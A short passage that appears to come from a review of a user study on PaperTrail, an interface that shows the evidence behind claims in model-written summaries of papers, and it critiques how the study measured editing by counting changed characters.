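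The 26 participants worked on two tasks, using PaperTrail and an ordinary interface that only cited sources. In each task they questioned a model about papers and then edited a text the model had written. They trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but their confidence in the finished text and the amount they edited did not differ. They liked the idea of seeing the evidence for each claim, but they found the interface cluttered and had trouble using all the information within the time limit.

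The result suggests that a warning is not enough when acting on it takes effort, but it does not prove that participants left the errors in place. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured editing by the number of characters changed relative to the text's length. Changing "lowers" to "lowered" takes two character edits, while rewording a sentence for style might take fifty. A participant could therefore restore every lost qualifier and still appear to have edited very little. Planting known errors and counting how many of them participants corrected would measure correction directly.
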